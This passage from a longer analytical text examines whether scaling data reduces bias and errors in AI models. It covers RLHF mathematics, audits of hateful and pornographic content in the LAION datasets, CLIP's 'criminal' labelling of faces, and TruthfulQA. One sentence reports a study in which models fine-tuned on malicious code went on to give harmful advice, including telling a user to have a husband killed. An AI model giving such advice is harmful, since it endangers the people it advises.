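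The loss formula supports the first premise, at least for pretraining. But the probabilities in *p* differ for each passage, so a model that matches the whole corpus also matches its most careful parts. In the earlier medical example, a small model that cannot distinguish medical pages from forum posts would give answer A a probability of 34% everywhere, while a larger model with more data can learn to give it 90% after text that resembles a medical page. If A is correct, scaling has improved the answer without changing the mixture of sources.

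The large model gives that better answer only if the prompt or later training leads it to write like a medical site. It would also imitate a forum post more accurately, and would then give A a probability of just 10%. Using careful sources does not remove historical bias either, because accurate text also contains it.

### Does bias follow from the design?

Resnik argues that harmful bias is an inevitable consequence of how developers currently design large language models, so "there is no bug to be fixed". The argument rests on three statements about nurses that are statistically true in the United States today: they work in healthcare, tend to wear blue on the job, and tend to choose dresses for formal events.

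Resnik argues that a language model has no basis for distinguishing among three facts about nurses, because it learns all of them as patterns in the distribution of words. The first, that nurses work in healthcare, is part of what "nurse" means. The second, that they often wear blue work clothes, happens to be true, and nobody minds if a person or a program uses it to guess who is a nurse. The third, that they prefer dresses, also happens to be true, but a party guest who used it to guess that a woman was a nurse and the man beside her was not would cause offence. Learning to associate "nurse" with either "hospital" or "she" lowers the model's training loss, even though the first association comes from the meaning of the word and the second from an unequal society.

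This is right about the training objective but probably too strong about what a model can learn from it, because the three statements show up differently in text. People write about male nurses, but rarely about nurses who have nothing to do with healthcare. They also write complaints, etiquette guides and employment policies against guessing people's jobs from their sex. A model that predicts this text well has to learn something about which guesses people object to. Resnik accepts that a model can describe the distinction and that a direct prompt can make its answers less biased, but replies that good answers to direct questions do not show that the underlying bias has gone. Resnik cites a 2024 study by Valentin Hofmann and colleagues, in which models that described African Americans in positive terms still showed prejudice against their dialect.

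The information needed to avoid a biased inference may well be in the corpus, but pretraining does not reward using it. When a pronoun is uncertain, using the stereotype lowers the loss. A larger corpus with the same proportions does not change this, and Resnik's thesis is convincing on this point.

### A different objective after pretraining

The first premise describes pretraining, and assistants also go through post-training. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", as Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes. Resnik doubts that this stage can solve the problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Developers usually also penalise the model for moving too far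 from its pretrained version, since without a penalty it may drift into gibberish that happens to score well. In a common form, training maximises

average reward − β · KL(new model‖pretrained model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Resnik concludes that developers have to compromise between removing harmful patterns and keeping the useful ones that pretraining produced.

The penalty still allows large changes to the pretrained model's probabilities. The best solution to this formula multiplies the pretrained probability of each answer by exp(reward/β), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a pretrained model gives a myth a probability of 70% and the correct answer 30%, and the correct answer earns one more point of reward than the myth. If β is 0.5, the odds of the correct answer rise by a factor of about 7.4, which lifts its probability from 30% to 76%. If β is 0.1,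 the correct answer becomes almost certain. The assistant can therefore give the correct answer even when the myth is more common in the corpus.

The pretrained model still matters for answers to which it assigns a very low probability. If the correct answer started with a probability of 1 in 10,000, the same reward with β at 0.5 would raise it only to about 7 in 10,000. The calculation holds only if the raters know the correct answer and their feedback covers the question.

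Resnik also objects that a few raters replace the biases of millions of writers with their own, and that norms change, sometimes faster than developers release models. During the Great Depression, for instance, people looked down on those who wore glasses. Resnik adds that changing one behaviour can affect others unpredictably, and compares mitigation to squeezing a balloon, which bulges in one place when pressed in another. Jan Betley and colleagues, for example, trained models to write malicious code and found that the models also gave harmful advice unrelated to software, in one case telling a user to have a husband killed.

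Side effects can also be useful. When Joshi and colleagues trained Alpaca on true answers to some questions, it became more truthful on unrelated ones. The balloon comparison holds only if the total amount of bias stays the same, which researchers would have to measure. Resnik's evidence shows that post-training can hide a bias or move it elsewhere, but not that it always will. Resnik suggests remedies that go further than post-training, such as building models that represent a word's stable meaning separately from what it conveys in a particular context, so that "nurse" would carry no information about gender by default.

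### Who decides what the model should match?

The second premise assumes that people agree on what they want from a model. They do when the question is someone's birthday or whether bats can see. But they disagree about what share of image results for "CEO" should show women, and about what they want from an essay on the death penalty. A corpus that departs from one group's ideal may therefore match another's.

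Diaz and Madaio (2024), in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale*, use this disagreement to challenge the claim that models improve as their datasets grow. A scaling law tracks a single metric as a proxy for the quality people care about. They argue that this metric depends on whose data are in the test set, and that a larger test set tends to include more groups of people, who can have incompatible ideas of a good answer. They conclude that the risk of one metric concealing a conflict grows with the size of the dataset.

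The second step follows from ordinary sampling. If a community makes up one person in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 people will probably include none of its members, while a sample of a million will include about 100. Web corpora are not random samples, so they may miss some communities however large they are. Diaz and Madaio mention people who rely on radio, people with low literacy, and people who use the internet mainly on phones and publish no pages that a crawler can read.

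An average can hide worse performance on one group even if everyone accepts the metric. Suppose 90% of a test set is English and 10% is Telugu. If the loss on English falls from 2.0 to 1.8 and the loss on Telugu rises from 3.0 to 3.5, the average still falls, from 2.10 to 1.97. Something like this, which researchers call the curse of multilinguality, can happen when many languages share a model's limited capacity. Diaz and Madaio expect a similar effect for the values of different communities.

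Separate scores for each language would reveal the problem with Telugu but would not settle a disagreement about what to measure. Diaz and Madaio cite research on fairness in India, where caste and religion matter in ways that measures based on American discrimination law do not capture. A model could improve on every American measure of fairness and still discriminate by caste.

This is a good reason to distrust claims that a model has improved for everyone, but it does not show that any particular group is worse off. The conflicts exist before anyone collects the data, and a larger test set makes them easier to detect because it contains enough people from small groups to score each group separately. More training data may also help those groups. A language with a 0.01% share has 100 million tokens in a corpus of a trillion, compared with 100,000 in a corpus of a billion. For many questions,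 such as sums and dates, all groups need the same answer. The objection is strongest for questions of value, where a bigger corpus cannot settle whose preferences should count.

### When new data change the mixture

The third premise is the weakest because new data may differ from the old. If 60% of the pharmacists in a corpus are men and developers add an equal amount of text in which half are men, the share falls to 55%. To reach 51%, they need nine times as much new text as old. If 70% of the pharmacists in the new text are men, the share rises. Whether the share rises or falls depends on what the new text contains, and the amount of text affects only how far it moves.

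New pages can also supply facts that the corpus lacked, such as a person's birthday, even if the proportion of true to false pages stays the same. Scaling therefore reduces errors caused by missing facts, at least for facts that the new pages repeat often enough.

Patel and Han's experiments show how much the choice of data can matter. They combined publicly documented model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public corpora from the same period, trained small models on each combination, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At their largest budget, about 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. A model on that budget probably trains on only a few billion tokens, fewer than the 9 billion in the 2019 corpus. If so, even the oldest corpus was large enough, and most of the gain from data must come from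 which text the models were trained on. The benchmarks did not measure bias, so the result does not show that the better corpora were also fairer.

Selecting better text conflicts with the demand for more of it. A strict filter leaves less text, so developers who want a long training run have to repeat that text dozens of times. Patel and Han cite evidence that this works less well than training on a larger dataset of lower average quality. A developer trying to minimise the loss may therefore relax the filter and accept a worse mixture. But of the 25 data recipes that Yahia and colleagues compared, the one that kept only the most educational 3% of the pages had the best score for stereotypes.

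The third premise is therefore a claim about how developers enlarge datasets in practice. If they take more pages from the same crawls with the same filters, the old proportions will largely persist. If they relax the filters to collect more data, the proportions may get worse. Abeba Birhane and colleagues examined this possibility by comparing a smaller and a larger version of LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web.

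## Birhane's audits of web datasets

Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin, argues that a dataset's size cannot make up for careless collection. Between 2020 and 2024, Birhane and several co-authors, most often the machine-learning researcher Vinay Prabhu, published four dataset audits. The audits examined pictures and their captions, not the text corpora of language models, but the later ones covered captions from Common Crawl. Two of these later audits compared a smaller dataset with a larger one from the same makers, showing directly how the mix of content changes as a dataset grows.

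### Tiny Images and ImageNet

Prabhu and Birhane's *Large Image Datasets: A Pyrrhic Win for Computer Vision?* (2020) examined two collections that researchers had used for years to train image classifiers. One was Tiny Images, which held about 80 million pictures of 32 by 32 pixels. Its makers took tens of thousands of nouns from WordNet, a database of English words, and used software to download whatever image search engines returned for each noun. WordNet includes slurs, so thousands of pictures were labelled with racist or sexist insults. Such a label is prejudice rather than historical bias, because it contains no fact about the person in the picture.

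The Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew Tiny Images in June 2020 and asked researchers to delete their copies. Its makers said the pictures were too small for people to recognise reliably, so even checking them all by hand would not guarantee a clean dataset.

Prabhu and Birhane found that ImageNet contained pornography and voyeuristic photographs taken without the subjects' consent. ImageNet's curators had already recommended removing 2,674 of its 2,832 categories of people because the labels were offensive or described something a picture cannot show. *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021) points out that developers largely ignored the recommendation and continued to train models on the unfiltered version.

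### Alt text, CLIP and LAION

Newer image datasets, like the one used to train ALIGN, pair each picture with its alt text. Alt text is meant to describe pictures to blind people who use screen readers, but some site owners fill it with keywords to rank higher in search results, and others enter a file name or leave it blank.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns from such pairs in the same way as ALIGN. It turns the picture and the text into a list of numbers each. The usual measure of how well the two lists match is cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones.

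OpenAI did not publish the 400 million image-text pairs on which it trained CLIP. LAION, a non-profit group, built LAION-400M from Common Crawl as an open equivalent. It used CLIP to measure the similarity between each image and its text, and discarded every pair that scored below 0.30. The dataset has about 414 million pairs.

A filter of this kind can pass on CLIP's biases. Birhane and colleagues gave CLIP an official portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions. The caption that called her an astronaut scored 0.28, and one that called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit scored 0.31. LAION's filter would have kept only the false caption. But the false caption also mentions her smile and the colour of her clothes, both visible in the picture, and these details may have raised its score more than "housewife" did. Still, the example shows that the filter measures how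 well a caption fits a picture according to CLIP, not whether the caption is true.

### What searches of LAION-400M found

Birhane and colleagues began their audit with a search page that LAION had published with the dataset. Searches for ordinary words such as "aunty", "Nigerian" and "Latina" returned pictures from pornographic sites, some of them showing rape. The search page used CLIP to rank its results, so CLIP's associations may have pushed these pictures to the top.

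The researchers searched the dataset's captions directly and found 34,516 with the word "Desi", which refers to people and things from South Asia. In 34.1% of these cases, the caption or web address also contained at least one of seven terms, including "porn", "sex", "adult" and "hot". The share was 28.2% for "Latina" and about 16% for "nun".

These shares may be too high. The researchers describe a simple string match, and if it counted parts of words, "hot" would have matched every address containing "photo". LAION's own image filter rated 9,327 of the 11,782 suspect "Desi" pictures as unlikely to be unsafe. Birhane and colleagues took this as evidence that the filter was unreliable, but false matches would also produce this disagreement. The audit showed that LAION-400M contained violent and pornographic material that its makers' checks had missed, but it did not establish how much.

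### Counting hateful captions

In 2022 LAION released a much larger collection, whose English part, LAION-2B-en, has 2.32 billion image-caption pairs. *Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether hateful captions were more common in LAION-2B-en than in LAION-400M.

LAION distributes the smaller dataset in 32 files and the larger one in 128. The researchers drew 100,000 captions from each file and ran them through pysentimiento, an open-source language classifier. It gives every caption three scores between 0 and 1, for hateful language, for language targeted at a particular person or group, and for aggression. From these scores they calculated the Hate Content Rate:

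HCR(t) = 100 × (captions scoring above t) / (captions in the sample)

Here t is a threshold that the researchers choose. They report a rate for each type of language and a combined rate, which counts a caption if any of its three scores is above t. The table gives the combined rate at t = 0.5. The last row gives each rate multiplied by the size of the full dataset.

| | LAION-400M | LAION-2B-en |
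|---|---|---|
| Captions sampled | 3.2 million | 12.8 million |
| Hate Content Rate | 0.298% | 0.344% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.292–0.304% | 0.341–0.347% |
| Implied number in the full dataset | 1.2 million | 8.0 million |

The abstract reports an increase of nearly 12%, which is a deliberately cautious figure. Birhane and colleagues compared the bottom of the larger dataset's interval with the top of the smaller one's:

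(0.341 − 0.304) / 0.304 ≈ 12%

The two rates, 0.298% and 0.344%, give the best estimate of the increase, which is about 15%, or 46 more flagged captions in every 100,000. Most of the growth in the number of flagged captions comes from the dataset's size. At a rate of 0.298%, LAION-2B-en would still have about 6.9 million of them, and the higher rate adds roughly 1.1 million.

Sampling error can't explain the difference. The larger dataset had the higher rate at every threshold, and its average rate per file was also clearly higher, although the ranges overlapped. The researchers warn that ordinary confidence intervals can mislead because web pages link to and resemble one another. That is a good reason not to use a sample of LAION-400M to predict the rate in LAION-2B-en. It matters less for their own comparison, since a random sample of a finished dataset gives a sound estimate for that dataset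 even if its pages are related.

The audit also tested whether LAION's image filter would catch the hateful captions. Among pictures the filter rated as probably unsafe, about 6% of captions scored above 0.5 for hateful language, compared with 0.24% among the rest. But the filter rated so few pictures this way that removing them all would leave roughly two-thirds of the hateful captions in the dataset. Some of the worst captions, including ones about sexual violence against women, accompanied inoffensive pictures.

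### Possible reasons for the increase

LAION lowered its similarity threshold from 0.30 to 0.28 for LAION-2B-en, which let in captions that fit their pictures less well. Birhane and colleagues name this as a possible cause of the higher rate. They also suggest that LAION may have drawn more heavily on low-quality parts of Common Crawl while trying to build a larger dataset.

If the looser filter caused the increase, the result reflects filtering rather than scale as such. The two can be hard to separate, because relaxing a filter is one of the easiest ways to enlarge a dataset. LAION had said in 2021 that a similarity threshold of 0.28 or 0.29 often seemed acceptable, but that it had chosen 0.30 to be conservative. The dataset's files list the similarity of every pair, so researchers could recalculate the rate for the part of LAION-2B-en above 0.30. If the rate fell back to 0.298%, the filter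 would be the likely explanation.

Two datasets also allow only one comparison. A rate that rises between 400 million and 2 billion pairs might keep rising, level off or fall in a larger collection. A scaling law needs measurements at many sizes, although Birhane and colleagues titled an earlier version of the work *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*.

The results in *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) also depend on one classifier, and some of the paper's sample captions show how broad its category of hate is. A caption jokingly asking readers to tell a man to burn his trousers scored 0.517 for aggression, enough to count towards the combined rate. A headline claiming that President Biden's spending would go to illegal immigrants scored 0.902 for hateful language, though many readers would call it a political opinion, even if they disliked it.

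When hateful captions are rare, harmless captions flagged by mistake can make up most of the count. Suppose 0.1% of captions are hateful and the classifier catches 80% of them, which adds 0.08 percentage points to the measured rate. If it also wrongly flags 0.22% of the harmless captions, the measured rate is 0.30%, and nearly three-quarters of the flagged captions are harmless. An increase to 0.34% could then come from more hateful captions or from more harmless captions of the kind the classifier wrongly flags. Birhane and colleagues recommend repeating the count with other classifiers.

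Hateful language is also different from historical bias. Captions that accurately describe male surgeons don't raise the Hate Content Rate, even if there are a million of them. The comparison is therefore evidence about prejudice in web text, but it doesn't show whether the larger dataset associates jobs with men or women more strongly than the smaller one does.

### Testing models on 597 faces

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) examined the effects of dataset size on trained models. They used OpenCLIP, a public collection of CLIP-style models, because it includes models with the same design trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B-en.

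The test pictures came from the Chicago Face Database, which contains photos of 597 people who agreed to take part and chose their own race and gender from a short list. All wear the same grey T-shirt and a neutral expression. For each face, the model had to choose among eight captions. One was "A photo of a criminal", and the others replaced "criminal" with "human being", "animal", "gorilla", "chimpanzee", "orangutan", "thief" or "suspicious person". Every label except "human being" came from a bias test that OpenAI had run on CLIP.

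To choose a label, the model computes the cosine similarity between the face and each caption, multiplies it by 100, and converts the results into probabilities:

P(label j) = exp(100 · cⱼ) / Σₖ exp(100 · cₖ)

Here cⱼ is the face's similarity to caption j. The factor of 100 turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. If a face has a similarity of 0.24 to "A photo of a criminal" and 0.22 to "A photo of a human being", and much lower similarities to the other captions, the probabilities are about 88% and 12%. A shift of a few hundredths in similarity can therefore change the label for most of a group.

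The paper covers 14 models, but several are copies saved one pass apart in the same training run, and only three designs were available with both datasets. ViT-B-32 and ViT-B-16 each have about 150 million parameters, and ViT-L-14 has 428 million. The table shows how often the label "criminal" came first, with LAION-400M results to the left of each arrow and LAION-2B-en results to the right.

| Group | ViT-B-32 | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-14 |
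|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 99% → 80% | 89% → 49% | 12% → 77% |
| Latino men | 98% → 51% | 84% → 38% | 2% → 71% |
| White men | 89% → 33% | 63% → 27% | 8% → 61% |
| Asian men | 89% → 10% | 42% → 10% | 0% → 29% |
| Black women | 81% → 8% | 44% → 33% | 21% → 41% |
| Latina women | 16% → 1% | 21% → 14% | 4% → 39% |
| White women | 9% → 1% | 13% → 21% | 2% → 23% |
| Asian women | 11% → 0% | 7% → 2% | 0% → 7% |

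The abstract reports that the probability of the label "criminal" rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men in the larger models, and fell by 20% and 47% in the smaller ones. These changes are in percentage points, so an increase from 12% to 77% is reported as 65%, although it makes the label more than six times as common. The increases come from only one larger design, ViT-L-14, and the decreases from only one smaller design, ViT-B-32.

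With the larger dataset, ViT-L-14 applied the label more often to every group, including white men, and the gap between Black and white men grew from about 4 points to 16. ViT-B-32 applied the label less often, but its gap grew from 10 points to 46. Its gap had been small with the smaller dataset because it had labeled nearly every man a criminal. In ViT-B-16, the gap narrowed slightly, from 26 points to 23.

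The paper's breakdown by label changes the interpretation of the rise in ViT-L-14. In the pair of models used for the breakdown, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" was 63 percentage points higher with the larger dataset, while the share labelled "suspicious person" was 65 points lower. The share labelled "human being" hardly changed. Both models gave nearly all the Black men an offensive label, but the model trained on the larger dataset used the harsher one more often. The change for white women was more fundamental, because the share labelled "human being" fell by 56 points as more were labelled "criminal" or "suspicious person".

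The paper also reports that models trained on more data were less likely to label people as apes, but the rate was already close to zero in the models trained on less data. The breakdown shows falls of about one percentage point for Black men and Black women and two for Latina women, all in ViT-B-32. These groups had 93, 104 and 56 people, so each fall amounts to one face, and three faces are too few to show that scaling reduces this kind of error.

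#### The earlier version of the test

Birhane and colleagues included a first version of this test in their 2023 preprint, using only ViT-L-14. The model labelled 14.0% of Black men as criminals when trained on LAION-400M and 77.4% when trained on LAION-2B-en. The later paper gives 12.4% for LAION-400M. That equals 11.5 of the 93 men, so the figure is probably an average of two saved copies of the model. The results otherwise agree.

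With the same change of dataset, the model's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 73.9% to 75.4%, but the share of all faces it labelled "human being" fell from 18.6% to 9.4%. A developer who checked only ImageNet accuracy would have seen a modest improvement and missed the drop.

The preprint concluded that a larger dataset made racist labelling worse. It also acknowledged that different labels, caption wording or model designs could reverse the result, and gave the two smaller designs as examples. Results for those designs, published in 2024, did go in the opposite direction. Together, the findings support the claim that a larger dataset doesn't reliably remove this bias. They don't support a general rule that more data makes it worse, or that more data increases bias in large models and reduces it in small ones, since only one large design was tested.

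The models also differed in how long they were trained. Judging by the names of the saved models, ViT-L-14 was trained on about 13 billion examples from LAION-400M and 32 billion from LAION-2B-en, counting repeats. Longer training could strengthen an association regardless of dataset size. The photographs may also have affected the results, because an unsmiling face against a plain background looks rather like a police photograph. This might make the models more likely to label people in every group "criminal", but it would not explain why Black men receive the label more often than white men.

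### Evidence from more models and datasets

Later studies compared many more models. *Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) compared OpenAI's CLIP models with OpenCLIP models, which use the same training method but different data. The OpenCLIP models became more biased when their LAION training data grew from 400 million to 2 billion image-text pairs. When both datasets contained 400 million pairs, OpenAI's produced more gender bias and LAION's produced more racial bias.

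Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. They adapted the association test that Caliskan and colleagues had used on word embeddings. For each word or picture w, they calculated s(w), its average similarity to pleasant things minus its average similarity to unpleasant things. The bias between two groups X and Y is then

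d = [mean of s over X − mean of s over Y] / (standard deviation of s over both groups)

A d of zero means that the model associates both groups equally with pleasant things. Ghate and colleagues found that the choice of dataset was the strongest predictor of d, and that neither dataset size nor model size had a significant effect. Bias was lowest with datasets such as Conceptual 12M, whose makers had replaced people's names in the captions with a general word for a person. It was highest with DFN, a family of datasets that a neural network selects for quality, where d was about 0.6 higher than with Conceptual 12M.

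Using 26 datasets instead of two removes one objection to Birhane's comparison. But the analysis controlled for dataset family, so it could detect an effect of scale only from size differences within a family. The overall result also pools tests of race, gender and age with harmless ones, such as whether a model associates flowers with pleasantness more than it does insects. A better model should distinguish flowers from insects more clearly, so part of DFN's higher score may reflect skill rather than prejudice.

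Results from a different kind of test favour larger and better-selected datasets. In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) examined 194 models on tasks with a misleading clue. One task was to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men are rare in that collection, so a model that uses gender as a clue will miss them. Another task was to identify types of car pasted onto unusual backgrounds. The researchers recorded each model's accuracy on the group it handled worst.

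Models trained on larger datasets tended to do better on the worst group, with correlations of 0.57 for hair and 0.41 for cars. The number of parameters made no difference for cars. Data selection also mattered. Among datasets of about 2 billion pairs, average worst-group accuracy on cars was 78.7% for one selected by a neural network and 54.1% for an unfiltered crawl. A DFN dataset had the best score for hair, although Ghate and colleagues had found the strongest biased associations in the same family.

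The two findings about DFN are compatible. Its filter selects images whose captions describe them well, which helps a model recognise a blond man as blond, but recognising hair colour fairly is only a small part of treating people fairly. The filter does not remove associations between groups of people and unpleasant words, and cleaner captions may even make them easier to learn.

A model trained on more data can also learn subtler biases. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* examined 43 CLIP models. Only those trained on the largest dataset reproduced people's snap judgements about qualities that a photograph cannot show, such as trustworthiness. This is consistent with the argument about scale, since a model that fits its data more closely also learns the weaker patterns in them.

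### Connecting captions with a model's bias

Birhane's audits compared datasets and models separately, so they could not show which captions had led to which model behaviour. Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) tried to make that connection in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. They recovered about 91% of the pictures in LAION-400M and used software to mark every visible person. After dropping people who appeared too small to classify, they labelled almost 200 million people by apparent gender and apparent race or ethnicity.

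The labels record how people look to a classifier, not how they identify themselves. In a sample of 648 pictures, the race labels agreed with two human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, which was only moderately. For more than half of the people, the classifier had too little information to assign a race. The gender labels were more reliable. The classifier never confused men with women in the sample, though it sometimes assigned a gender when the annotators thought the picture was unclear.

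About 42% of the people in the dataset were men and 35% were women. The researchers then selected captions containing any of 63 crime-related words. Men appeared with these captions 57% more often than expected from their share of the dataset. People who looked Black appeared 51% more often than expected and people who looked Middle Eastern 206% more often, while white people appeared 22% less often. The person in such a picture may be a victim, a police officer or an actor in a crime series, but a model trained to match pictures with captions can still learn to associate these groups with crime.

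This is a possible source of the "criminal" labels in Birhane's test. It does not explain why ViT-L-14 produced them more often when trained on more data, since Girrbach and colleagues labelled only the smaller dataset. The Chicago faces also have no category for Middle Eastern people, the group with by far the strongest association.

For gender, the researchers could compare the dataset with models directly. They took a list of words for social roles, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and kept the 2,261 that appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word, they took the matching pictures that showed only women or only men and calculated the share that showed women. They then measured how much closer CLIP placed the same word to pictures of women than to pictures of men.

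The correlation between the two measures was 0.75 to 0.84, depending on the test pictures. A linear fit explained 57% to 71% of the variation in the model's bias. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, which learned from related LAION data, it explained about 64%. The researchers summarise this as direct co-occurrence predicting 60–70% of gender bias.

That percentage measures how well the dataset predicts differences between words, not how much of the bias comes from the data. If a model exactly doubled every bias in its training data, a straight line would predict 100% of the variation even though half the bias came from amplification. The remaining 30–40% may reflect indirect associations, nonlinear relationships or errors in the labels rather than the model's design. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not change the captions and retrain the models, but it is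 much more detailed than the comparison of two ethnic groups in C4 and covers the whole dataset. The corresponding analysis for race was inconclusive because too few captions in the list accompanied pictures of people who were not white.

### From captions to text corpora

The LAION results do not measure how common hateful content is in a language model's training corpus. LAION and text corpora both start with Common Crawl, but LAION kept short captions that matched an image, while text corpora keep the main text of pages that pass quite different filters. A thousand-word page also has many more chances to contain something offensive than a ten-word caption.

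In *What's in the Box?* (2021), Alexandra Sasha Luccioni and Joseph Viviano audited the text of a sample of Common Crawl. According to the summary by Birhane and colleagues, they estimated that between 4.02% and 5.24% of the sample was hate speech, while 17.78% contained at least one phrase associated with hate. A page can contain such a phrase because it reports on racism or quotes a novel, so the higher figure is a poor estimate of hate speech. Because the result depends so much on the method, a rate from one classifier, such as the 0.298% for LAION-400M, means little unless the reader knows what the classifier counts.

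The amount of unwanted text also varies between languages. Isaac Caswell and colleagues examined CCAligned, a collection of translated sentences from Common Crawl that covers 119 languages. Birhane and colleagues report that more than 10% of the material was pornographic in 11 of the languages, and that the share reached 24% for pairs of English and Oromo, a language of Ethiopia and Kenya. An average over the whole collection would hide these differences. Training data for languages with few web pages can therefore be lower in quality as well as scarce.

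Yanai Elazar and colleagues audited both image captions and ordinary text in *What's In My Big Data?* (2023). They built tools to search very large datasets and count their contents, then applied them to ten datasets, including C4, the Pile and the captions of LAION-2B-en. They found toxic language, personal information and answers to benchmark tests. About half the documents in LAION-2B-en were duplicates, as were about half of those in RedPajama, a text corpus.

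Duplicate captions complicate Birhane's comparison of the two LAION datasets, because the Hate Content Rate counts a caption every time it appears. A shop that uses the same offensive slogan on 1,000 product pages can add 1,000 captions to the count. Removing duplicates from both datasets would show whether the larger one contains a wider range of hateful captions or just more copies of the same ones. Most developers of text corpora remove duplicates before training, so a rate measured before then may differ considerably from the rate in the text used to train a model.

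Comparing the ten collections cannot show whether text corpora get worse as they grow, because the collections differ in sources, filters and dates as well as size. For a fair test, researchers would build a small and a large corpus from the same crawls with the same filters, then score both with several classifiers. They would then repeat the comparison with the looser filters that developers use when they need more text.

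## What growth does to bias and accuracy in language models

Few studies of growth in language models have increased the training data alone. Many compare small and large models trained on the same text, so they measure the effect of model size, though people often cite them as evidence about "more data". Others increase training computation, which usually means enlarging both the model and its training data.

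### Larger models and popular myths

The best-known evidence that larger models can be less truthful comes from TruthfulQA, the benchmark on which Joshi and colleagues tested Alpaca. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) put 817 questions that each invite a common mistake to four families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-3 in four sizes. The models in each family were trained on the same corpus and differed only in size. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 replied only "You smash a mirror", while the largest replied that you will have seven years of bad luck.

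Lin and colleagues had expected this result. A larger model fits its corpus better, so it should make fewer mistakes in multiplication but repeat more of the myths in the corpus. They call these repeated myths "imitative falsehoods", which are much the same as inherited errors.

The scoring counts an answer as true if it states nothing false, even if it is irrelevant or just says "No comment", so the researchers also recorded whether each answer was informative. The table gives their results for GPT-3, and the last column shows the share of informative answers that were true.

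| Parameters | True | Informative | True and informative | True share of informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | 37.0% | 72.7% | 14.2% | 20% |
| 1.3 billion | 31.9% | 86.3% | 19.3% | 22% |
| 6.7 billion | 23.6% | 95.5% | 19.3% | 20% |
| 175 billion | 20.4% | 97.6% | 18.2% | 19% |

The largest model gave more false answers than the smallest, mainly because it gave informative answers more often. About the same share of each model's informative answers was false. In the other three families, the largest model's informative answers were true slightly or considerably more often than the smallest model's.

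Evasion can't be the whole explanation, because larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, where they couldn't evade the question. No model did significantly better than random guessing on that version.

The choice of questions also put the largest GPT-3 model at a disadvantage. The researchers selected 437 of the 817 questions by testing candidates on that model and discarding those it consistently answered correctly. On the other 380, its average truth score was 0.284, below the smallest model's 0.378 but slightly above the 0.258 of the model with 6.7 billion parameters. Scores showed a similar decline with size in a family of models that was not used to select the questions. When the researchers changed a few words to turn the questions into ordinary trivia, larger models did better, so the form of the questions probably did not cause the decline.

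### Why the trend turned

Within months, truthfulness was rising with size again in the largest versions of several newer models. One was an early model that Anthropic had trained to behave as though every conversation began with a prompt encouraging helpful, honest and harmless answers. Its truthfulness rose at the largest sizes with this training, but without it the same model became less truthful as it grew, as GPT-3 had.

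This suggests that a larger model has learned both the myth and the correction, and that later training affects which of them it gives. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 fits this explanation. Before post-training, GPT-4 did only slightly better on TruthfulQA than GPT-3.5, and afterwards it did much better. But larger versions of DeepMind's Gopher were also more truthful, and its developers filtered its pretraining data more heavily for high-quality sources, so the choice of training text may matter too.

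Even after the trend reversed, increasing size alone improved scores slowly. In a simple extrapolation by Lin and colleagues, OpenAI's InstructGPT would need 10²⁰ parameters to score 48% on the multiple-choice version, on which the human baseline was 95%. The researchers warned against relying too heavily on a line through three points, and expected faster progress in practice.

TruthfulQA is now a poor way to compare leading models. Its questions have been public since 2021, so newer training data may contain both the questions and the answers. Two outside reviewers disagreed with 6% to 7% of the reference answers they checked, which makes differences between very high scores hard to interpret. In 2025 Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed that simple rules could answer 79.6% of the multiple-choice questions correctly from the answer options alone. The benchmark's creators have since released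 a version with two options per question.

The early decline on TruthfulQA is one of many exceptions to steady improvement with scale. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 of them as pretraining loss fell. On the others, it was erratic, stayed flat, improved suddenly or got worse. Results also depended on the experimental setup. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one group's experiments but improved steadily in another's. Trends among small models are therefore a weak guide to how larger ones will perform.

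### Do varieties of English converge?

A model can improve for everyone and still improve faster for some groups than for others. To measure this, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, divided the loss on one kind of text by the loss on a baseline. If both losses follow a power law, the ratio does too:

G(F) = E₁(F) / E₀(F) = γ · F^Δβ

Here F is the amount of computation, E₁ is the loss on the text of interest and E₀ is the loss on the baseline. γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ measures how much faster the loss falls on the baseline. The gap closes if Δβ is negative and widens if it is positive.

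The ratio between two losses can rise even when the difference between them stays the same. Suppose the loss falls from 1.00 to 0.80 on American English and from 1.10 to 0.90 on Nigerian English. Both losses fall by 0.20, but their ratio rises from 1.10 to 1.125. A gap that widens by this measure does not mean the model has become worse at Nigerian English.

The researchers trained 255 models, 85 on each of three corpora, with budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ arithmetic operations. They measured the loss on written texts from the International Corpus of English, using American English as the baseline. For each budget, they chose the split between model size and data that gave the lowest loss.

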